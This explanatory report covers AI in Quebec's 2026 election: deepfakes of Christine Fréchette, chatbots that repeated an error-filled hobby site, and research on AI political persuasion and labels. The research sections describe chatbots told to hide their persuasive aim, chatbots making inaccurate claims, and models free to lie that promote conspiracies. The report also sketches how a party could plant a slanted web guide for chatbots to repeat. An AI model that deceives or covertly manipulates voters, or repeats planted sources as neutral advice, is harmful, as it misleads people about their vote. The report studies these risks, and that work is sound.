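One part was a survey of 407 Quebec citizens from an online panel, who answered in French or English between 28 August and 1 September. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population by region, age, gender, education and mother tongue. They give a margin of error of 5.4 percentage points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 330 people, but caution that this is approximate because panel members volunteer and are not randomly selected. A survey of this size can show that most people share a worry, but it would probably miss a shift of one or two points in voting intentions.

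The observatory also followed 346 candidates from the five main parties, 107 media accounts and 293 influencers on six social media platforms, and collected 77,671 posts between 1 and 29 August. An AI model sorted the posts into eighteen subjects, including artificial intelligence. The model could therefore identify candidates who wrote about AI, but it did not check whether they had used AI to make their posts.

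The list of candidates was also incomplete. The researchers took it from party websites on 17 August, ten days before the campaign opened, and were still updating it in early September. The endorsing parties alone eventually had 508 candidates. The list did not include public comments, the accounts of ordinary volunteers, or accounts that candidates used mainly for personal content. If a volunteer had posted a fake recording of a rival, the researchers would have known only if someone on their monitoring team happened to see it.

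### What voters worried about and what they used

On the day the campaign began, the observatory published its baseline, *L'environnement d'information à l'aube de l'élection québécoise de 2026*. Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026) found that 63 per cent of Quebecers were very or extremely concerned that AI-generated content could manipulate the public. For disinformation in general, the figure was 53 per cent, and for foreign interference in the Quebec election, only 15 per cent. More than 80 per cent had at least moderate confidence that Élections Québec would run the vote fairly.

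Many of these worried people already used AI to follow politics. In surveys of 656 Quebecers in July and August, 30 per cent had used a chatbot for information on politics and current affairs, and 37 per cent had received such information from the AI summaries that search engines now show above their results. Google turns its summaries on by default, so some people in the second group may not have chosen to use AI.

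Among people who had used chatbots for politics, 57 per cent had a fair amount or a lot of confidence in the accuracy of the answers, compared with 15 per cent of those who had not. Using chatbots may lead people to trust them, or perhaps only people who already trust them ask about politics. Either way, voters who use chatbots for politics are more likely than other voters to receive a wrong answer from one and to believe it.

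Lavigne and colleagues also described a campaign split between platforms. Candidates posted mostly on Facebook and Instagram, where Meta has blocked Canadian news since 2023, while news outlets posted mostly on platforms where candidates were less active. Facebook was still the network Quebecers used most for political news, and 41 per cent used it for this every week. If a candidate had posted a deceptive AI video on Facebook, a newspaper could not have posted a correction there.

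In the report, the researchers disclose that they used one AI model to classify posts and another, Anthropic's Claude, to write code, draft figures and assemble the report. The code of conduct would not require a party to disclose this much about a document that its staff had reviewed.

### The videos of Christine Fréchette

The observatory found no major incident in the first week of the campaign. It reported that AI-generated videos of party leaders seemed to be gaining popularity and that Fréchette was a particular target, but it did not class this as an incident.

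Several of the videos, some realistic and others cartoons, showed Fréchette passionately kissing Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister. They drew on a story that had spread after trade talks between Canada and the United States collapsed on 21 August. Some influencers and commentators suggested that Carney and Fréchette had arranged the collapse to help the CAQ. Howard Lutnick, a senior American trade official, had similarly accused Carney of manufacturing the breakdown to keep the PQ from winning.

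| Content | Author | Reach | Label or response reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A video of Fréchette and Carney kissing | A person hoping to run as an independent candidate | More than 130,000 views | None |
| Other videos of the two kissing, some realistic and some cartoons | Not named | Not given | None |
| Videos of Fréchette kissing other people | Not named | Not given | None |
| Videos that presented her as a man | Not named | Not given | None |
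| Videos that showed her as an animal obeying orders | Not named | Not given | None |

The code could not cover the one author whom the observatory described, an independent candidate, because only parties can endorse it. The 130,000 views do not represent 130,000 voters, because one person can watch a video several times and some viewers live outside Quebec or are too young to vote.

Most of these videos harmed Fréchette by mocking her in sexual terms or for being a woman, and they perhaps also harmed other women who were thinking of running for office. Few viewers can have mistaken a cartoon kiss for a real event. The observatory said it would keep watching this gendered side of the trend. CEST's opinion listed online violence of this kind among its nine risks.

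Neither the code nor the Election Act deals well with this kind of harm. The code's deepfake clause and the false-information offence both require an intent to deceive, which a cartoon doesn't show. A complaint against a party would therefore have to rest on the code's vaguer ban on cyberbullying and provocation. The realistic versions might be harder to judge, depending on what their creators intended and how they presented them.

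The observatory's description of the videos as "gaining popularity" was the impression of a team watching closely five weeks before the vote. The team did not count the videos or compare their number with an earlier campaign. Its account is good evidence that such videos existed and that at least one spread widely, but not of how common they were.

### More the work of citizens than of politicians

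Catherine Régis, who co-wrote the code, and Amélie Côté, also of Université de Montréal, published an analysis of AI in the campaign in The Conversation on 24 September. Its title, reproduced in Tolerance.ca's *L'IA dans la campagne électorale au Québec* (2026), gives their conclusion that AI was "l'œuvre de citoyens davantage que des politiciens" (the work of citizens more than of politicians).

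This fits what the observatory found in the first week. Citizens made no commitments under the code, so if most of the AI content came from them, a party code could affect only the smaller share.

The parties may have made little AI content because they had endorsed the code, but the finding doesn't establish that. Two of the four had said they would use no AI at all, which is more than the code asks. Others may have feared ridicule, or may have used AI for text and internal work that outsiders couldn't see. The PCQ offers a rough comparison, since it fought the same campaign without endorsing the code. If its official accounts had carried many more AI-made images than those of the other four parties, the code or the parties' separate promises would look more effective, though the PCQ might also have had a different taste in images.

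The number of items is also a poor measure of harm. A hundred citizens can each make a clip that a few dozen friends watch, while one video from a party leader's account reaches the leader's whole following, and candidates share it. According to the observatory's first update, 239 of the 561 posts about the trade dispute that candidates published between 22 and 29 August were shares of someone else's post, most often their leader's. A deceptive video from party headquarters would therefore have had a network of candidates to spread it, which a citizen's video lacks.

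The conclusion is also limited because Régis and Côté published it eleven days before the vote, with more than a quarter of the campaign left. A party that wanted to use a deceptive deepfake would have had good reason to wait until the last few days, when its rival would have the least time to answer.

### How a hobby website came to advise voters

The chatbot problem became public three days after the election, when McGill researchers spoke to a Canadian House of Commons committee. Aengus Bridgman, a political scientist who had led a study of chatbots during the campaign, estimated that 40 per cent of Quebec voters had asked a chatbot for election information, according to The Canadian Press' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear* (2026).

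Taylor Owen, also of McGill, told the committee that 39 per cent of ChatGPT's voting advice in the last three weeks of the campaign came from a single hobby website. Someone had built the site with AI, and it was full of errors.

Owen did not think anyone had planned this. Almost all Quebec newsrooms had blocked AI chatbots from collecting their articles, so the chatbots used other sources. ChatGPT drew on the hobby site, which was available and covered the election, and passed its AI-generated material on to voters who asked for advice. Owen concluded that many people had probably received false information.

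The chatbot errors were probably the more serious of the two problems. Viewers can usually tell that a cartoon of the premier as an animal is a joke, but a wrong statement about a party's programme looks just like a correct one. Chatbot users were also asking for help with their vote, when an error is most likely to matter.

The 39 per cent figure measures where ChatGPT's advice came from, not how much of it was false, since even a site full of errors has some correct information. It doesn't cover other chatbots, such as Gemini or Copilot. It also can't be combined with the 40 per cent figure to calculate how many voters were misled, because some people only asked where to vote, used another chatbot or checked the answer.

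The estimates of how many people used chatbots also measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Quebecers who had used a chatbot for information on politics and current affairs | July and August |
| About 20% | Quebecers who had used AI to compare parties and candidates | The campaign, up to mid-September |
| About 40% | Quebec voters who asked a chatbot for election information | The election |

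The first figure is from the baseline published by the observatory, which expected use to rise during the campaign. The second is from its 18 September update, cited in Agence Science-Presse's *L'IA et les élections* (2026), and the third is Bridgman's. They are compatible because voters ask about more than how the parties compare. The 40 per cent figure has since appeared elsewhere, including in The Canadian Press' *Why some Ontario voters are turning to AI chatbots* (2026), but this seems to be the same estimate repeated.

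Some English-speaking voters may have had a practical reason to use a chatbot. Because of the province's language law, Élections Québec sent voters its information in French only, for the first time in a general election, and English readers had to scan a code to get it in their language. They could just as easily have asked ChatGPT, but they would have had no way of knowing that most Quebec news was missing from the sources behind its answer.

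Voters could also compare parties with the Boussole électorale, an online questionnaire that places them on a map alongside the parties. Its critics complained in the first week that it put Québec solidaire too far left and the PQ at the extreme on questions of identity. They could argue this in public because everyone saw the same map. A chatbot's advice is private and varies with the question, so a party may never find out that a chatbot has misrepresented it.

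The code doesn't cover what happened, because ChatGPT is not a party's chatbot and the person who built the website had made no commitment. The false-information offence doesn't fit either, because nobody seems to have meant to mislead voters. CEST's proposal that chatbot makers send voters to a reliable source would have come closer to addressing the case, but a link to Élections Québec helps more with a question about polling hours than with one about which party has the better housing plan.

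News outlets could reduce the problem by opening their articles to chatbots during a campaign. They may be reluctant, since a reader who gets the substance of an article from ChatGPT has less reason to visit the newspaper's site. An agreement covering only election news for a few weeks might be easier to reach.

The MP Blaine Calkins called the episode "a little bit terrifying" and asked what someone could achieve on purpose if this could happen by accident. Owen agreed that the question was urgent. A party could try this deliberately without clearly breaking the code. Its staff could write a slanted guide to all five platforms, without using AI, and publish it on a site that chatbots can read. If ChatGPT then repeated the guide to voters as neutral advice, the party would not have used AI to generate the text, and it would be hard to argue that it had used AI to disseminate the text by putting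 up a web page. The code was written with parties that use AI to reach voters in mind, but in this case the voters would be the ones using it.

### Éric Duhaime's book

The publisher of a book by Éric Duhaime, the leader of the PCQ, reportedly confirmed that AI had largely written it.

Duhaime's party had not endorsed the code, so he broke no promise. Even if it had, he probably wouldn't have broken one. Someone presumably read the book before it went to print, which would have removed any duty to label it. It is also unclear whether a book that people choose to buy is a "political message".

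The objection to AI-written political books is more about candour than about ghostwriting or accuracy. Politicians have long put their names on books that other people wrote, and a text can be accurate whoever or whatever drafted it. But people read a politician's book partly to learn how the politician thinks, and they might value it less if they knew that a machine had written most of it. An author could disclose the use of AI in one sentence on the copyright page, but neither the code nor CEST's labelling proposal, which excludes text, would require this.

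### Whether the endorsing parties kept their promises

The findings that the observatory published in the first week, and those that its researchers presented to the committee, include no breach of the code by an endorsing party. For most of the promises, this is little evidence of compliance, because the researchers were watching for manipulation of the election and did not set out to audit the code.

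| Promise | What would show a breach | What the observatory's first update offers |
|---|---|---|
| No deepfakes meant to mislead voters (all four parties) | A fake that someone can trace to the party, with evidence of intent | It reported on AI videos of leaders and named no party as an author |
| No AI-created false accounts (all four) | A link between the accounts and the party | No finding; it followed the known accounts of candidates, media and influencers |
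| Marks of authenticity on political messages (all four) | Public posts without a mark | Not measured |
| Labels on AI messages that no human reviewed (all four) | The party's own records of who approved what | Not measured, and impossible to measure from public posts |
| Consent for personal data, and reasons for targeted messages (all four) | The party's data records, or complaints from recipients | Not measured |
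| No AI during the campaign (CAQ) | One AI-made image on an official account | Not measured |
| No AI "for electoral purposes" (QS's statement) | The same, or evidence of AI use inside the party | Not measured |

Only the first row comes close to a finding of no breach, and it covers one week. Anonymous authors made at least some of the videos, and the observatory did not rule out that some of these authors were party members.

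The rows on authenticity marks and on the CAQ's promise are different because anyone could still check them. The official posts are public, and many should still be online. A student could look for AI-generated images in the CAQ's Instagram posts from 27 August to 5 October. Finding one would show that the party broke its promise, while finding none would be weaker evidence that it kept it.

Checking the remaining promises requires the parties' internal records. There was no monitoring group to request those records, so in practice each party alone judged whether it had kept these promises.

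### Did AI affect the result?

Kathleen Couillard reviewed the evidence in a fact-checking column for Agence Science-Presse, a Quebec science news agency, on 8 October. She concluded that AI-made content had not had the impact on the Quebec election that people might have feared. She wrote that AI can pollute information, draw on bad sources and create false trends, but that so far nobody has been able to link any such misuse to the result of an election, in Quebec or elsewhere.

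AI may have contributed to the annulment of Romania's presidential vote even if no one has shown that it changed the count. A court can annul a vote because of interference without establishing how many people voted differently.

The conclusion about Quebec is reasonable but limited. The PQ won 28 per cent of the vote and the Liberals 24, and nothing in the observatory's first update suggests AI content on a scale that could explain that gap. The only evidence connecting the videos of Fréchette with her party's collapse is that the videos came first. The CAQ had governed for eight years, had changed leaders in April and was campaigning during a trade dispute, and any of these could have lost it more votes than the videos.

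However, a small effect would have been hard to detect. Researchers would need to know who had seen a video or received chatbot advice, and how those people would have voted otherwise. The chatbot companies have the conversations, but they don't know how users voted because the ballot is secret. Polls are too imprecise to detect a shift of a percentage point or less. Such a shift could still matter in a close riding, and the PQ finished only four seats short of a majority. The lack of a proven effect on the result is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but weak evidence against a small one in a few ridings.

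The column appeared on the same day that Owen and Bridgman spoke to the committee. Their account and Couillard's can both be true, because many voters can receive false information without the outcome changing, especially if the errors favour no party. But a voter who chose a party for a position it didn't hold is harmed even if the same government would have taken office, and so is a candidate who wins despite appearing in a degrading video.

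Monitoring also detects public uses of AI more easily than private ones. A video with 130,000 views is hard to miss, but researchers who follow public accounts would not see a cloned voice in calls to a few hundred telephones, a fake recording in a private group chat, or an email that a party's software wrote for one voter. A deception spread through these private channels can also work without any journalist or rival hearing of it in time to reply.

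## Whether AI messages move voters, and whether labels help

The code is based on the assumptions that AI can manipulate voters and that disclosure protects them. Experiments support a weaker version of the first assumption, which is that chatbots can change political opinions, sometimes by a lot, when people agree to talk with them. The second assumption has less support, because a label that only identifies a message as AI-made seems to have almost no effect on how persuasive the message is.

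Nearly all of this research concerns written messages and text conversations, so it is a poor guide to the effects of deepfake videos, including the degrading clips of party leaders in the 2026 campaign.

### Persuasive and deceptive chatbots

An AI system can change a voter's mind without deceiving them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as using deception to bypass that process.

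The code prohibits deception but mostly does not restrict persuasion. A party chatbot that lists the real advantages of the party's daycare plan is persuasive, but it becomes deceptive if it invents a rival's plan to close daycares or poses as a neutral adviser. An experiment in which a chatbot changes many minds therefore does not show that the code would have stopped the chatbot.

### The experiment in Canada's 2025 election

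During Canada's 2025 federal election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 1,530 Canadians hold a text conversation with a chatbot that argued for either Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, or Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. The team ran similar experiments on the 2024 American and 2025 Polish elections, and published all three in *Nature*.

According to *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Nature Asia's press release on the paper, the researchers told the model to be positive, respectful and factual, and to acknowledge the participant's views while making a strong case for its candidate. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

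In *Governing AI Persuasion*, the English version of the policy brief on federal law, Lin reports that a single conversation of 6 to 10 minutes with a chatbot had a large effect. One in 11 voters who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot switched to Carney, and 1 in 13 who talked to the pro-Poilievre chatbot switched to Poilievre.

Lin also sums this up as "at least 1 in 13 voters switched their votes", where "at least" presumably reflects the lower of the two rates. This overstates the finding, because participants changed the preference they stated to researchers, and nobody knows how they voted. Some people also change their answer from one survey to the next anyway, and the brief doesn't say how many did so without such a conversation.

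The fraction may not apply to every voter either, since someone who already plans to vote for Poilievre can't switch to him. Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*, a digest of press coverage, reports the American experiment's rates as shares of people who at first said they would not vote for the candidate. One in 35 of them switched to Donald Trump and one in 21 to Kamala Harris. The Canadian rates may be calculated the same way.

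If 1,500 voters in a riding each had such a conversation with the chatbot of a party they didn't already support, and 1 in 13 switched, that would be about 115 voters. The net effect depends on how many voters switch in each direction.

| Who holds the conversations | Switch to party A | Switch to party B | Net gain for A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,500 with A's chatbot | 115 | 0 | 115 |
| 1,200 with A's, 300 with B's | 92 | 23 | 69 |
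| 750 with each | 58 | 58 | 0 |

The table counts only the votes each party gains. A voter who leaves B for A also takes a vote away from B, so 115 such voters would change the gap between the two parties by 230. In a contest among five parties, as in Quebec, many switchers would come from the other three parties and change the gap by only one vote each. If 500 of the 1,500 voters in the first row already supported A, A would gain only about 77 votes.

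The gain would also shrink with time. In the American experiment, about 30 per cent of the immediate effect lasted more than a month. If the effect on votes in Quebec faded at the same rate, which nobody has tested, about 35 of the 115 voters would still support party A a month later. A party would therefore gain far more votes from a conversation in the last week of the campaign than from one at the start.

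The shift in Canada was unusually large, at about 10 percentage points according to Lin, compared with 0.5 to 2 points for television and digital advertising. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) and Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* give different American figures, but in both the average shifts among opposing voters are no more than about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Science News reports that the chatbots seldom changed how Americans planned to vote, which suggests that they could matter more where people are still undecided. Quebec in 2026 was probably closer to the Canadian case, since the PCQ gained considerable ground during the campaign.

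The chatbots were more persuasive when they argued from facts and policy than when they discussed a candidate's personality. In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts. Lin adds that techniques that make an AI system more persuasive, such as packing its answers with information, tend to make it less accurate.

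David Rand, a senior author of the *Nature* paper, told AIhub that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". Party leaflets have always done this, and the code doesn't call for chatbots to be more balanced than leaflets.

### Why a campaign is harder than a study

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and spent several minutes with the chatbot, but a campaign first has to get voters to answer. In the 2026 American midterms, some campaigns tried to do this by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes the campaign of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who used chatbots to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI". Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day.

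Evidence from one campaign suggests that most people ignore AI messages. The campaign reported that only 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted responded, according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). At that rate, a party would have to text about 88,000 people, more than the electorate of a typical Quebec riding, to start 1,500 conversations. Some of those who replied would stop before reading the chatbot's full argument.

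Tadepalli argues more broadly from the midterm results. Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of at least $187 million in AI-generated advertising, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots and a weaker reason for doubt than the low response rate, because most of the money went to advertisements and many other things can cause a late swing.

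The cost of reaching people also narrows the gap between AI and older methods. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. But Simon cites a separate estimate by Chen and other colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half would interest campaigns, but it is a much smaller advantage than the experiments suggest.

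### The best human persuaders against AI

In the most demanding comparison so far, AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in the United Kingdom and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again.

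The researchers helped the human side by letting the 56 debaters, four of them world champions, choose the issues, paying them for about eight hours of research and offering bonuses of up to £1,000. Most later returned for another round, after eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
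|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the AI had to write short messages at a human pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

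The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. A voter may therefore be unable to tell whether a persuasive chatbot is deceptive, even when that determines whether a party has broken the code.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by 7 pence, compared with a chat on a neutral subject. This shows an effect on behaviour as well as on survey answers, but donating a few pence is very different from voting.

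When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A party that used a chatbot a year before an election would lose most of what it gained unless it kept talking to the same people.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that hid its aim

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026), a field experiment, found a much smaller effect under conditions closer to ordinary life. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

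Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The open conversation worked about as well as one would expect from the earlier research by Hackenburg and colleagues. The difference was mostly that people received less argument than in a persuasion experiment, where the chatbot argues about one policy for the whole conversation. In ordinary use, people ask for recipes or help with an email, and a chatbot that is secretly trying to persuade them has to wait for a chance to do so. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

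Timing may also explain part of the gap. If the researchers measured opinions soon after the open conversation, its effect had little time to fade, while any effect of a hidden argument in the first week had almost two months to fade.

The result is less reassuring for the last weeks of an election campaign. About 40 per cent of Quebec voters reportedly asked a chatbot for election information in 2026, so these voters raised politics themselves. A chatbot with a hidden preference would have had far more chances to promote it to them than to people who seldom mentioned an economic policy. Only the company behind a popular chatbot, or someone able to influence its answers, could exploit this on a large scale, and the code does not bind either of them.

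### What labels and warnings change

A label can do little if it tells people what they already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for one side. Everyone used the same chatbot and learned that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation, but the researchers varied what else they disclosed.

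Participants who received no further notice moved 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and those who saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated moved practically the same amount, 13.1 points. Nearly all of those shown the label remembered it afterwards, so they had noticed it. But in every group, with or without a label, 98 to 99 per cent of participants knew they had talked to an AI.

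Another group saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, which set out the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to conceal its persuasive goal. They moved only 6.3 points. They also argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative, thought less of the campaign's methods and wanted stronger penalties for it. The AI label alone did not hurt the campaign's standing in this way.

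Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the purpose, the method and the concealment together, so it is unclear which part of the disclosure caused the effect. Participants in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and many changed their minds anyway. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, found no detectable loss of persuasion when researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, though it could not rule out a moderate loss. People may not mind a chatbot that argues openly, and may react mainly to learning that someone told it to hide its aim.

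Labels on written messages have worked no better than labels on chatbots. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read policy messages labeled as written by either AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the label, but it made no difference to how much the messages persuaded them.

A label might even help a party reach its opponents. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing political message when they thought AI had written it. They were also more willing to share it and felt less hostile toward the other side. This doesn't contradict the American result, since people can be open to a message without accepting it, but it weakens the idea that people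 automatically become guarded when they see an "AI" label.

Warnings about the sender's motives have more effect, but they can weaken true messages as well as false ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A warning that the chatbot was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28 per cent. Because the chatbot was correcting the misconception, people who saw the warning were less likely to give it up. A party could exploit this by calling any chatbot that corrected its claims a tool of its rivals.

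General education about AI may offer some protection without singling anyone out. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning that participants read before talking to a persuasive AI system. The result gives some support to the code's commitment to promote AI literacy, which is one of its vaguest.

None of these studies shows that labels are useless on pictures and videos. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that people scrolling through a feed may not know who or what produced a post, so they can learn something new from a label. A viewer who mistakes a fake riot for a real one has more to learn from a "made with AI" label than someone who is already talking to a chatbot.

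They also don't show how labels affect trust in unlabelled content. If voters get used to seeing labels on some AI content, they might assume that a picture without one is real. This would be a particular problem under the code, since parties don't have to label AI content that a person has approved. People can also misremember whether they saw a label. Almost 30 per cent of the British participants who saw no AI label remembered seeing one.

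### What the code would allow a party chatbot to do

The code largely permits an endorsing party to put a chatbot on its website that introduces itself as an AI system working for the party, makes only true claims and argues hard for the party's programme. The party would have to label the chatbot's political answers and send voters to official information about how to vote, but these duties would not make the chatbot much less persuasive.

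Many people would see nothing wrong with parties using chatbots to persuade voters, since parties have always sent canvassers to people's doors and a chat is easier to end than a doorstep conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could help small groups compete with richer ones, and could leave people better informed if its claims are accurate. The worry is more about scale and privacy, because a rival can answer a speech or a poster but not thousands of private conversations it never sees.

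The chatbot would come closer to breaking the code if the party told it to hide its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave their chatbot this instruction as part of the prompt that had worked best in earlier research. The instruction might deceive nobody on a website covered in party logos, but in a text message from "your local election helper" it would be good evidence of an intent to deceive.

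False claims are likely to be the bigger problem. At 37 claims per conversation, 1,500 conversations would contain about 55,500 claims, far more than a campaign could check. The party might not intend any of the errors, but if it launched such a system knowing that nobody would check its answers, it could hardly excuse the errors as the ordinary carelessness that the code tolerates.

A party could reduce this risk simply by instructing its AI models to provide only accurate information. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans. When the models were free to lie, they could raise belief in a theory as well as lower it. Telling them to be accurate made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, though such an instruction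 didn't prevent every error in the *Nature* experiments.

The code's rules on personal data would limit persuasion less than one might expect. In a British study with more than 42,000 participants, which Simon describes, tailoring a chatbot's answers to a person's attitudes and demographics made them only slightly more persuasive, while including more facts made them much more persuasive. A chatbot with no information about a voter could therefore be almost as persuasive as one with a detailed file. Consent to data collection still protects privacy, and data can help a party decide whom to contact.

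The code does not call for disclosing a chatbot's actual instructions, the disclosure that worked best in the British experiment. A party has little reason to disclose them voluntarily, because it could lose about half of the chatbot's effect and some goodwill, while a rival that showed only an AI label would lose nothing. Lin proposes that federal law require a permanent notice identifying the AI system and its sponsor. That is close to the plain label some British participants saw, though naming a party might make voters warier than an unnamed campaign did.

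Another of Lin's proposals may be more useful. Sponsors of persuasive chatbots would have to keep a written record of what the chatbot may promote, which claims it must avoid and when it should hand over to a person, and give that record to election authorities on request. Voters wouldn't see the record, so it wouldn't protect them during the conversation. But an investigator with the real instructions could catch a party that misstated its chatbot's purpose in a public notice, a risk Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn about.
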